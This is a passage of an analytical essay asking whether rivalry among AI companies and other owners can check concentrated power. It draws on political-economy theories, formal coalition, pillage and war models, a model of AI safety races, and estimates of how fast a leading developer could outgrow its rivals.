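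*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) gives a simple condition for a credible threat of revolution. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolution would destroy. The poor have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ if they revolted and took everything left, so they gain from revolution only if θ > μ. If the rich receive 60% and a revolution would destroy 40%, the poor would go from 40% of the original income to 60%.

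Elites also weigh the taxes they would pay under democracy against the cost of repression. When inequality is extreme, they would lose so much that they prefer repression, while in very equal countries the poor have little to demand. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democratisation to be most likely at intermediate levels of inequality. Ansell and Samuels found no support for this. Even when they fitted a curve that could bend downwards, the estimated chance of democratisation kept rising up to a Gini of about 0.53, a level higher than in roughly three-quarters of the autocracies they studied.

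Rivalry among owners matters little in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, because a serious enough threat of revolt would make even a united elite yield. Without a credible threat, ten competing companies could all refuse to yield. AI could both strengthen and weaken this threat. It may increase the share of income going to the rich, giving the poor more to gain from a revolt. But if machines do the policing, no soldier or police officer can refuse to fire, and a revolt might destroy a great deal and win nothing.

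### The enforcer of property

Secure property gives an owner the means to resist a ruler. A company that owns its data centre can refuse to run a ministry's surveillance software without worrying that a landlord will retaliate. But an owner's title depends on whoever enforces it, normally the courts and police. The enforcers may take the property themselves, as factory owners fear in Ansell and Samuels's account, or owners may get the enforcers to serve the owners' interests.

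Konstantin Sonin's *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (2003) argues, with the Russian oligarchs of the 1990s in mind, that rich owners may not want property rights enforced well. Where courts and police are weak, people pay for their own protection, such as guards, lawyers and friends in office. The rich can afford more of it, and the same guards and friends can help them take from people who have less. Reliable courts would remove that advantage, so the rich oppose the courts that everyone else needs, and the economy can get stuck with slow growth and high inequality.

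Sonin's rich owners resist the public institutions that Ansell and Samuels's rising owners demand. Which side an owner takes depends largely on whether it has more to fear from the ruler than to gain from weaker neighbours, and on how cheaply it can defend itself. An AI company with the best cyber-defence loses little if the police are bad at investigating hacking, whereas a start-up might lose its only model. By Sonin's reasoning, the largest AI companies should worry a lot about seizure by the state and much less about theft by others. They would then want courts that can restrain the government but not the companies themselves.

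Owners can also buy influence over the enforcer. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Luigi Zingales (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. In Akimitsu's summary, market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to acquire political power. Akimitsu also cites a 2008 model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which elites respond to a change in formal institutions by investing in informal power. Much the same people can therefore keep making the decisions after a country introduces fairer rules.

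Strong price competition helps by leaving companies less profit to spend on lobbying and less to defend. But a handful of very profitable rivals can share an interest in cheap electricity, weak copyright and low taxes, and one company's lobbying on these also helps the others. Carvalho adds that if AI displaces workers, governments will lose income tax revenue just as more people need support. They would then have to make a deal with the AI companies over corporate taxes, and he expects the companies to get a say in how the money is spent.

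### Who can use an asset best

Another branch of economics asks who should own an asset to get the most value from it. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) define ownership as holding residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used when neither contract nor law specifies it. This right matters because no contract can cover every event.

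Suppose Tern, the invented AI developer that rents its chips from Northgate, could spend $40 million adapting its software to those chips and gain $60 million. Once Tern has spent the money, Northgate can threaten not to renew the lease unless it gets half of the gain. That would leave Tern with $30 million, less than it spent, so it doesn't invest, and the two companies together miss out on $20 million. If Tern owned the chips, it would keep the whole $60 million and would make the investment. But Northgate would then have less reason to invest in improving the site, so the better owner is the company whose investment matters more.

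Hart and Moore derived general rules of ownership from this kind of bargaining. A person whose skill is essential to an asset should own it, and assets that are useful only in combination should have the same owner. No more than one party should hold a veto over an asset, since each holder can demand payment for agreeing to its use. Giving one company a veto over another's chips would therefore be inefficient under this theory, even though it would be a strong check on power. Efficiency here means only the joint income of the parties to the bargain, which leaves out effects on others, such as people under surveillance.

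Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) apply this theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge belongs to the person on the spot, who cannot easily pass it to a central planner. A shop manager may know which customers pay their debts and which supplier is about to fail. Because the shop is worth much less without her, it makes sense for her to own it, perhaps as a franchise. If an AI system can record what she knows and learn to make her decisions, a head office can own that knowledge. The case for her owning the shop then weakens, and combining the knowledge of thousands of shops may favour a single owner.

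This argument concerns what would be efficient, and actual outcomes could differ. Managers who expect a system to replace them may refuse to teach it. AI could also give small shops the legal and financial expertise that only a head office can afford today, which would favour independent owners. But if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about the main effect, AI would reduce the number of independent owners, the class that Ansell and Samuels, and Harrington long before them, relied on to resist a ruler. This would not require seizing property, because the owners would sell voluntarily.

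### Losing the need for other people

These accounts all assume that the powerful need other people. Kings needed soldiers and taxpayers, and factory owners needed healthy, literate workers. Carvalho argues that AI and robots could end this dependence. In his view, elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power because unrest threatened their safety and stopped production, and they supported schools and public health because they needed capable workers. If machines can do the work, strikes no longer stop production, and elites get no return from paying to educate other people's children.

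He also expects AI to make unrest less likely. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases reduced the unrest.

Carvalho illustrates the change with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and taxes, and uses the profit to buy food and clothes. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that farm its land and run its household. It would need few workers or customers, and the government would have hardly any transactions to tax. He points out that even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food.

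On this argument, distributed ownership would not be enough. Carvalho says that elites could stop depending on other people's labour whether or not a few companies dominate AI. If powerful AI turned out to be cheap, the winners might be a broader group of people with capital and connections, but they would still have little need for anyone else's labour. These owners could restrain one another and still neglect the public.

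Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, and it would require a lot of technical progress, since software alone cannot harvest wheat or repair a power line. Dependence on human labor would probably also end sooner in some jobs than in others. Electricians and chip engineers might keep a lot of bargaining power after most office workers had lost theirs, though it is less clear that they would use it on anyone else's behalf.

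*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they run on human labour, taxes and attention. If AI gradually replaces the human contribution to each, people lose influence over all of them, and the losses compound. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and is then less likely to regulate the companies.

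Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is enough to make this happen, without a conspiracy or even a selfish elite. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, and a cautious country may fear falling behind a reckless one. In their account, rivalry among owners, which is supposed to be the safeguard, helps push people aside. Eventually the owners themselves could hand over so many decisions that they no longer control much.

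### Consumers, courts and allies

One reply is that owners will still need customers, just as AI companies today depend on the people and businesses that pay for their models. But people who have lost their wages can only be customers if someone gives them money, and if that money comes from taxing the owners, the owners gain nothing overall by getting part of it back as sales. Companies can also sell to one another, and Carvalho considers the possibility that a small elite would trade critical resources only among its own members.

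Owners will also need someone to settle their disputes. Rivals that lease chips to one another and hold one another's shares have a strong interest in reliable courts, and establishing such courts for elites is the first step that North and colleagues describe. Ordinary people benefit if those courts are open to everyone. If the owners use private arbitrators instead, they can have dependable law among themselves while the public has very little legal protection.

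Rivalry between elites is more likely to help other people when one elite needs allies. In an extension of their game, Ansell and Samuels let the bourgeoisie rebel together with the masses. The joint rebellion is more likely to succeed and costs the bourgeoisie less, but the masses then control taxes and set them higher. Suppose that the richer bourgeoisie in the earlier example has an 80% chance of winning with the masses' help, at a cost of 5, and that the new government would tax it at 30% and provide services worth 15 to it. Victory would be worth 35 to the bourgeoisie, and its expected net gain would be 23. It could expect only 12.5 from rebelling alone, so it invites the masses to join and accepts the higher taxes.

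If the masses add nothing to the chance of winning and don't reduce the cost, the net gain from a joint rebellion falls to 5.75 and the bourgeoisie rebels alone. An AI company in conflict with a rival or a government would face the same calculation. It would have reason to seek public support as long as votes, boycotts or disobedient soldiers could decide the outcome. Replacing the soldiers with robots would weaken that reason, though votes would still have some influence as long as elections did.

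In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that if several AI companies are in a stalemate, none may be able to assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. Ordinary democratic rules would then continue, and voters could tax the owners heavily. He finds this "pretty likely". An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require the owners to care about the public. Formal models of coalitions can address whether the stalemate would hold, but even a stable stalemate might not lead to heavy taxes, because the companies could lobby together against them.

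There is some evidence that democracies can survive very unequal ownership. Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, studied more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards and found that inequality had no effect on the quality of democracy, however they measured either one. They think this is because democracy protects the property of the rich fairly well, so the rich have little reason to undermine it. But they measured democracy by procedures such as free elections, and the rich can get their way without interfering with those. Their data also come entirely from economies that needed workers. They discuss a bargain in which workers restrain their wage demands and capitalists keep investing, but workers whom nobody wants to hire would gain nothing from it.

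Competition policy might preserve some of the rivalry. Carvalho wants regulators to stop judging mergers mainly by their effect on consumers and return to the older aim of preventing private concentrations of power that threaten democracy. He also wants them to look beyond market shares. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of ten smaller companies, each of which does the same again. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion with a claim to about 30% of their profits. A regulator that only counted companies would find 111 and could miss that one person controlled them all.

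More competition would also give customers the protection Friedman described, the freedom to leave. Competition policy is meant to keep the elite divided, but Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying against it, and he concedes that citizens may have to rely on rival elite factions to get it passed. The policy may therefore pass only if the elite is already divided.

### Who is protected

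These accounts differ fairly clearly in the invented case of an interior ministry that uses an AI model to track its critics. Ansell and Samuels would expect owners to resist if the ministry could use the same tools against them. If the owners won a general rule against such surveillance, the critics would be safer too. If the ministry offered to leave the owners alone, they would lose most of their reason to resist. The privileges that North and colleagues describe would likewise keep the peace among the owners but leave the critics no safer, unless the rules were later extended to cover them.

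Sonin and Zingales give the critics less reason to expect protection, because the largest owners may prefer weak courts or already have influence over the ministry. The property-rights theory of the firm is about who should own the model to get the most value from it, and leaves out the critics' safety.

Acemoglu and Robinson describe the most direct protection for the critics, which comes from the critics' own ability to cause trouble. Carvalho and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this protection. None of the accounts gives good grounds for thinking that rivalry among owners will by itself protect other people. Rivalry is most likely to protect them when an owner needs outsiders' help against a rival, or can protect itself only through a rule that covers everyone. AI companies still depend on many workers, customers and voters, so the public is in a better position to bargain for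 such rules now than it would be after losing that leverage.

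## Formal models of power divided among a few owners

Whether a stalemate between AI companies would last depends partly on which owners could together overpower the rest, and on whether the winners would then turn on one another. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of this problem, mostly to study countries, juntas and lawless societies. Only the last model in this section is about AI. Applying the others to AI means treating an owner's share of frontier compute as its strength in a fight. A fight here is anything that disables a rival or takes its resources without its consent, such as sabotage, theft or persuading a government to seize its data centres.

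### Safety through being needed

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models countries that hold different amounts of a single resource, which they both want and fight with. Any group with more than half of the resource can take everything from the rest without losing anything itself. Every country knows what the others hold. Each wants more but puts its own survival first, so it will never help another country get past half.

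In the model, an owner is safe if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is a group that holds more than half of the total but would lose its majority if any one member left. When others threaten such an owner, it can offer its support to partners who cannot win without it. An owner that belongs to no minimal winning coalition has nothing to offer, because any majority it joined would still be a majority without it.

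Suppose four AI companies own 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute. The minimal winning coalitions are 40 with 30, 40 with 20, and 30 with 20 and 10. The smallest company is safe because the companies with 30 and 20 hold exactly half between them and need its 10 for a majority. If it sells one unit to the second-largest company, the holdings become 40, 31, 20 and 9. The companies with 31 and 20 then have 51 without it, while those with 40 and 9 have only 49. No majority coalition needs the smallest company any more, so the others can divide up its chips.

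A company with more than 50 can take everything without help. A company with exactly 50 can neither defeat all the others together nor be defeated by them, but adding any one of them, however small, would give it a majority. By the rule above, every other owner is then safe.

This lets threatened owners protect themselves by giving up some of their units. If the owners with 40 and 30 units plan to attack those with 20 and 10, the two victims can together offer ten units to the largest owner. It would then have 50 without a fight, and it couldn't hope for more by attacking, because its partner would never let it pass 50. The victims survive with a total of 20 units instead of 30.

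*Balance of Power and System Stability* distinguishes between a system's stability and its resource stability. A system is stable if every state in it can guarantee its own survival, and resource stable if each state can also keep what it has. Rivalry can preserve states' independence without protecting their resources, so a small AI company might stay in business only by repeatedly handing chips or customers to a larger one.

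A second paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1990), removed any outside party that could enforce agreements and found that a balance of power could still protect every state. Niou and Ordeshook described this as true of at least one abstract world and compared it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. That description is fair, because the result shows that a balance can work without an outside enforcer, but real owners may not meet the conditions for it. In the example, the smallest company's safety depended on a single unit, and public estimates of who uses how much compute are far less precise than that.

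### Coalitions without binding promises

If two owners combine to destroy a third, nothing then stops the stronger of the two from destroying its partner, and a partner who foresees this may refuse to help. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this fear, and a junta is the natural example. The final version appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

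Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the current group's power can expel the rest, who get nothing. The remaining members share the benefits in proportion to their power, and may then expel one another by the same rule, even if they promised to stop.

The groups that last are self-enforcing coalitions, in which no subgroup is both powerful enough to expel the rest and stable enough to survive doing so. The definition refers to itself, so one applies it to the smallest groups first and then to larger ones.

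A single owner is stable because nobody is left to expel it. When two owners have unequal power, the arrangement is unstable because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power. If their powers are 3 and 4, the owner with 4 expels the other and rules alone.

Three owners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are stable. The total is 12, so no single owner has a majority, but any two do. The owners with 3 and 4 could expel the owner with 5, but the owner with 4 would then expel the owner with 3. The owner with 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker partner in every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three owners survive, even if they dislike one another.

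Now add an owner with a power of 10, which brings the total to 22. A group needs more than 11 to win.

| Group that might expel the others | Combined power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The 3, the 4 and the 5 | 12 | They would hold together |
| The 10 and any one other | 13 to 15 | The 10 would expel its partner |
| The 10 and any two others | 17 to 19 | The 10 would outweigh both partners and expel them |

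The newcomer, with a power of 10, cannot win alone, and none of the others can safely join it. The other three can trust one another not to attempt further expulsions, so they expel it. Here distributed ownership works as its defenders hope, because the smaller owners combine against the one that threatens them. But if the newcomer had a power of 13, it would have a majority by itself and would expel all three. The check therefore fails completely once one owner is even slightly stronger than the others combined.

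An owner may even do better with less power, because others can then risk a partnership with it. Suppose the newcomer arrives with 3.5 instead of 10. The owners with 3, 3.5 and 4 then hold a majority, 10.5 out of 15.5, and form a stable trio. Each gets a larger share in this trio than in a group that includes the owner with 5, so they expel that owner and the newcomer survives.

The same reasoning applies to owners who are nearly equal in power, with differences just large enough to prevent exact ties. A group of three is stable, as above, but a group of four is not, because three of them can expel the fourth and then hold together. Groups of five and six also shrink to three, since even among six, some trio has slightly more than half of the power. With seven, a trio is too weak to win. Four, five or six of them could win but would then break up, so nobody tries to expel anyone and all seven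 survive. Repeating the argument shows that stable groups have 2ᵏ − 1 members (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on).

In the model, the number of owners is therefore an unreliable measure of safety. A merger that reduces three companies to two can end with only one. If a fourth company joins three of nearly equal power, one of the four is expelled, possibly one of the original three. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. This prediction is much looser than the exact sequence, and more believable.

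The owners' powers never change in this model, but in AI they change all the time. If the owner with power 5 grows to 8 while the others stay at 3 and 4, it has more than half of the total of 15 and can expel both. The other two would want to expel it before that happens, but the weaker of them would still fear being expelled next by the stronger.

### When wealth itself is power

In the junta model, an expelled member's power disappears, whereas chips taken from their owner make whoever takes them stronger. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) studies games in which any coalition can pillage a weaker one, with certain success and without using up any resources. In the paper's leading example, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

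Under the rule for changing ownership, the people who would gain from a proposed division of wealth can impose it if they currently hold more wealth than the people who would lose. Anyone whose holdings would stay the same takes no side.

Jordan looked for a stable set, which is a list of divisions of wealth where nobody can impose a move from one listed division to another, but somebody can impose a move from any unlisted division to a listed one. He found that exactly one stable set exists when wealth is power. In each of its divisions, every owner holds either nothing or the total halved zero or more times, such as all of it, a half, a quarter or an eighth.

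With 100 units and three owners, only three patterns survive, though any owner can take any position:

- one has 100 and the others have nothing;
- two have 50 each and the third has nothing;
- one has 50 and the other two have 25 each.

The last of these contains a real balance of power. The owner with 50 and one owner with 25 could easily take everything from the third. But if they ended with 60 and 40, the larger would then take the 40 as well, leaving its former partner with nothing. Each small owner is therefore safer if the other keeps its share, because together they exactly match the largest owner. This works even if the small owners dislike each other and never talk, as long as each understands what would follow from helping the largest.

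But a small change in holdings can upset the balance. With holdings of 52, 24 and 24, the largest owner outweighs the other two combined and takes everything. An equal division is stable among four owners but not among three, because two of the three would rob the other and stop at 50 each, when neither can beat its partner.

That last result contradicts the junta model, where three near-equal owners are stable. If three companies have 36, 33 and 31 units and power is fixed, the first two dare not expel the third, because they would be left unequal. If they can divide the third company's chips so that each ends up with 50 units, they have no such fear. Which model fits depends partly on the asset. A company's engineers and experience are hard to transfer, but chips can be divided to make the partners equal. Even then, both partners would have to trust that the split was exact.

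Later work has complicated the predictions. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) allows some owners to be powerful for reasons other than their wealth. For n owners, where n is more than four, it constructs games with up to 2 to the power (n − 1)/3 stable sets, so seven owners could have four. In these games, knowing who owns what is not enough to predict which balance will prevail. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) lets owners differ in how much they contribute to a coalition's power. With three owners, there is either one stable set or none.

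Beliefs about rightful ownership may help sustain a division of wealth. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) reports that the balance of power alone is usually too delicate to support every efficient division, meaning one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. A broader solution concept that accounts for which holdings people regard as legitimate can support all of these divisions for many kinds of power. An AI company might therefore be safer than its share of the chips would suggest if people in the industry regard theft as outrageous.

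Pillage games fit model weights badly because they hold total wealth fixed, and copying weights would raise it. Theft of weights could even make owners more equal, since the victim would keep the original, whereas theft of chips would ruin the victim.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

In the models so far, the owners' strength has changed only when one took something from another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied the case where one side expects to become weaker even if nothing is taken from it. Because fighting destroys things, both sides would always prefer some peaceful division to war. They may still fight, because the side that will be stronger later cannot commit to honouring the division. Acemoglu and Robinson saw the same commitment problem in concessions to the poor.

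Suppose Tern, the invented AI developer, is about to finish a model that would put it well ahead of an equal competitor, Petrel. Let the total value at stake be 1, and let p be Tern's chance of winning an all-out fight today. That chance will soon rise to p + Δ. A fight destroys a fraction d of the value, and the winner takes what remains. Assume for now that the shift comes soon enough that we can ignore the time before it.

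1. If Petrel attacks today, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).
2. If it waits, Tern could later expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) from a fight, and so will accept no less in a settlement. Petrel can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).
3. Petrel therefore attacks today if (1 − p)(1 − d) is greater than 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

The terms in p cancel, which leaves

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is the coming increase in what Tern could win by force, and the right side is the damage a fight would do. Petrel attacks if the left side is larger.

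Suppose Petrel and Tern each have a 50% chance of winning a fight today, Tern's chance will soon rise to 80%, and a fight would destroy 10% of a total worth 100. Petrel can expect 45 from attacking now. If it waits, Tern will be able to expect 72 from fighting and won't accept less, which leaves Petrel at most 28. Both companies would sign an enforceable contract to share equally, because 50 each is better than the 45 each expects from fighting today. Without such a contract, Petrel attacks now because it knows Tern would demand more than half later.

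Petrel would wait if a fight would destroy more than about 23% of the value. Mutual vulnerability therefore helps here, because companies that could wreck each other's data centres have more reason to accept an uneven future than companies that could seize the data centres intact.

Time also helps. Let s be the fraction of the total value that arrives before the shift. Tern could give Petrel all of it as compensation, and the condition for an attack becomes

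[Δ − s(p + Δ)](1 − d) > d

In the example, peace is possible once s reaches about 24%. At 30%, Petrel would receive 30 immediately and could keep about 20 of the remaining 70, for a total of nearly 50. A lead that builds over several profitable years therefore leaves room for payment in advance, but one that arrives in a few weeks leaves very little. The model doesn't specify how fast AI leads grow.

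Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. In one, whoever strikes first has an advantage. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, no division is safe when 2f(1 − d) > d. With f at 10 percentage points and damage d at 10%, the left side is 18% and the right side is 10%. Even two equal companies would then have reason to attack, because holding back gives the other the advantage. This is a worry for AI if cyberattacks favour the attacker and do little damage to what the attacker wants.

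The other situation arises when a concession makes the rival stronger. Powell builds on an earlier model by the political scientist James Fearon, in which a state can peacefully give up territory piece by piece if each piece shifts the balance only slightly. A sudden jump in power can lead to war. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, war is guaranteed only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points when d is 10%. Leasing a rival a few thousand more chips each month is more like giving up territory in small pieces, while handing over the weights of a much better model could be a sudden jump.

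Deterrence also costs money. Suppose Petrel could keep half of the value, 50, but only by spending 15 of it on security for as long as Tern existed. Peace would then be worth 35 to Petrel and a fight 45, so it would do better to fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have thought deterrence would work, and doubted only whether the country could afford it forever.

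Powell (2004) showed that the same mechanism underlies models of coups, secessionist civil wars and other conflicts. That range is a reason to take it seriously, although fitting many models is weaker support than predicting many events. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Powell's and Fearon's models imply that rising states will not start wars, because such states gain by waiting. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that started wars. If they are right, Tern might attack too, perhaps because it fears that Petrel will block its growth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise such models for explaining why fighting starts but not how it could lead to peace. In Powell's simple version, the loser disappears, whereas an AI company that survived a sabotage attempt would probably be more hostile afterwards.

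Petrel's attack would be a check on Tern in that it might stop Tern from dominating. But d includes only damage to the two companies. If the fight cut off hospitals that used their models, neither company would count that loss unless it had to pay for it. The companies might therefore fight even when this would leave everyone else worse off.

### How rivalry affects caution

Rivals can also endanger people without attacking one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a single race in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

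Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

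Each team makes the choice that is best for it given what the others choose, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

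s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams would take full precautions, but five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Each of the five has only a small chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being careless.

When every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap g, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − g, where s is the leader's safety level. It then succeeds with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), so overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most g/e. With e at 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 must keep its safety level at or below 0.3 to deter overtaking, while one with a gap of 1 can take full precautions.

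In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so only less capable teams take risks. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | μ = 2, e = 1: two teams | μ = 2, e = 1: five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
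| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. A careless winner would then have to be a less capable team, which could win only if all the teams were weak, and that is unlikely with five teams.

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but it is not always highest when every team knows all of them. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, 67% if both teams know both, and 78% if each knows only its own.

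These results count against two of the conditions for a working check. Owners of similar strength can restrain one another more easily, but in this model a narrow gap makes the leader careless. Owners also need to see what their rivals are doing, but the harmful information in the model is about capability, and a team that learns of a rival's carelessness can respond only by racing harder. Seeing more might make teams safer if they could inspect one another's precautions and punish carelessness.

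In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always makes the race safer. They suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Shareholdings between AI companies could have a similar effect, since a company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins. But the stake also makes the company less independent, so shareholdings that make owners more cautious may also make them worse at policing one another.

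Real AI companies release one model after another, and a careless release can cost them money without ending the race. This weakens the assumption that a single finish decides the outcome. The formal model fits better if one AI system could give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage.

### Courts, voters, secrecy and leases

The biggest thing these models leave out is a court that can make owners keep their promises. With such a court, Tern could sign a contract to share its future gains, and Petrel would have no reason to attack. Two unequal owners could agree not to expel each other, so two owners would not be reduced to one. A regulator that enforced a high minimum level of safety could likewise stop the race from becoming more dangerous as teams join. But if one owner becomes powerful enough to ignore the court's judgments, the original results return.

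Leases can reverse the results about majorities. Suppose a company uses 55 of 100 units of compute but rents 10 of them from a small landlord. If the landlord withdraws those 10 and joins the others, the company loses its majority, 45 to 55. The company therefore needs the landlord, which gives the landlord a check on it. Leases can also destroy a balance. In the stable group of 3, 4 and 5, suppose the member with 4 rents all its chips from the member with 5. The larger member could take them back and hold 9 against 3, so it would no longer need an ally.

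Concern for its reputation might stop a strong owner from betraying a weaker partner if it expects to need other partners later. This could keep two unequal owners allied for a long time. Reputation offers less protection if the betrayal would give the strong owner control of everything, because it would then no longer need anyone's trust.

The first four models also assume that every owner knows how strong the others are. An owner that can hide its growth may pass half before the others form a coalition against it. Secrecy could also prevent Petrel's attack, since Petrel won't respond to a lead it hasn't noticed. But a company that can't tell whether its rival is about to pull ahead may attack on a false suspicion. Powell points out that uncertainty can cause fights by itself, because a side that doesn't know how much its opponent would accept may offer too little.

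Voters don't need wealth to have power. Suppose three people have wealth of 80, 10 and 10. When wealth is power, the person with 80 takes everything. If a majority of those affected can decide, the two poorer people can take from the richest. But majority rule doesn't by itself produce a settled division. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) analyses games with majority rule and finds that with an even number of players, four or more, no stable set treats all the players alike.

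Most people own no frontier compute, so they have no power in the models where power comes from resources alone. No coalition needs them to reach a majority, and no owner has to offer them anything. The race model includes a disaster but counts only the teams' losses from it.

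## Whether a leading developer can outrun its rivals

In the formal models of coalitions, a balance among owners fails once one of them has more power than all the others combined. Whether the leading AI developer reaches that point depends on how fast it grows and how fast its rivals can copy it.

### Growth against copying

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described these two opposing forces in his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*. Increasing returns favour the leader, because an organisation with twice the resources of another can often make more than twice the progress, which leaves it with still more to invest. Diffusion helps its rivals, who copy its ideas, hire away its staff, take its products apart to see how they work, and buy the same tools.

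Increasing returns in AI come partly from revenue. A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy chips for the next model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused much of that year's 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips. Higher prices hurt smaller developers most. But Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI in revenue, so its growth also helped a follower catch up.

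Buterin argues that technology now favours the leader. Large organisations used to lose much of their advantage to slow communication and to employees with interests of their own, and automation reduces some of those losses. Closed products also weaken diffusion, because someone who bought a machine could open it and learn to build another, but someone who pays for a model through an interface cannot. As a result, more people use the technology but its owner keeps control. Buterin wants governments to require more diffusion.

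The interface does leak something, however. A rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

A simple model, which is not Buterin's own, combines the two forces. Let A be the leader's capability and B the follower's. Their growth rates are

leader: gA^r

follower: gB^r + d(A/B − 1)

Here g sets the basic speed of progress, r is the strength of increasing returns, and d is the speed of diffusion. The last term is larger when the follower is further behind, because it has more to copy.

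If r is 0, both companies grow equally fast on their own, and any diffusion narrows the gap. Suppose instead that r is 1, g is 0.5 a year and d is 0.8. With A at 2 and B at 1, the leader grows at 100% a year. The follower grows at 130%, 50% from its own work and 80% from copying, so it gains on the leader. But if A were 4 and B were 2, the leader would grow at 200% and the follower at only 180%. The follower would fall further behind because copying would still add only 80 percentage points, while the difference between the two companies' own growth rates would have doubled from 50 points to 100.

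When r is 1, the follower gains on the leader only while gB, the growth from its own work, is below d. Growth can't follow this version of the model for long, because capability would become infinite within a finite time, but a leader might need only a short period of such growth.

### What a lead in months is worth

People usually describe a lead, the time by which one developer's capabilities precede a rival's, in months. Its practical value depends on how fast capability is growing. If effective capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

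2^(L/D)

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. To keep the gap at a factor of 2 at the faster rate, the follower would have to cut its delay to one month.

Suppose a leader has four equal followers, each four months behind, and that strength is proportional to capability. If capability doubles every four months, the leader has a third of the total strength and the followers together can easily outweigh it. If capability grows 16-fold in that time, the leader has 80% and could defeat all four together. A change this quick would also leave little time to compensate a rival considering a preventive attack.

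Strength is probably not proportional to capability in most contests. A model that is 16 times as capable at research doesn't give its owner 16 times as many lawyers or power stations. But the example shows that a stable gap in months isn't reassuring if progress is accelerating.

### The gaps between released models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The institute used it to identify the best model at each date and measure how long each one led. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after that, up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

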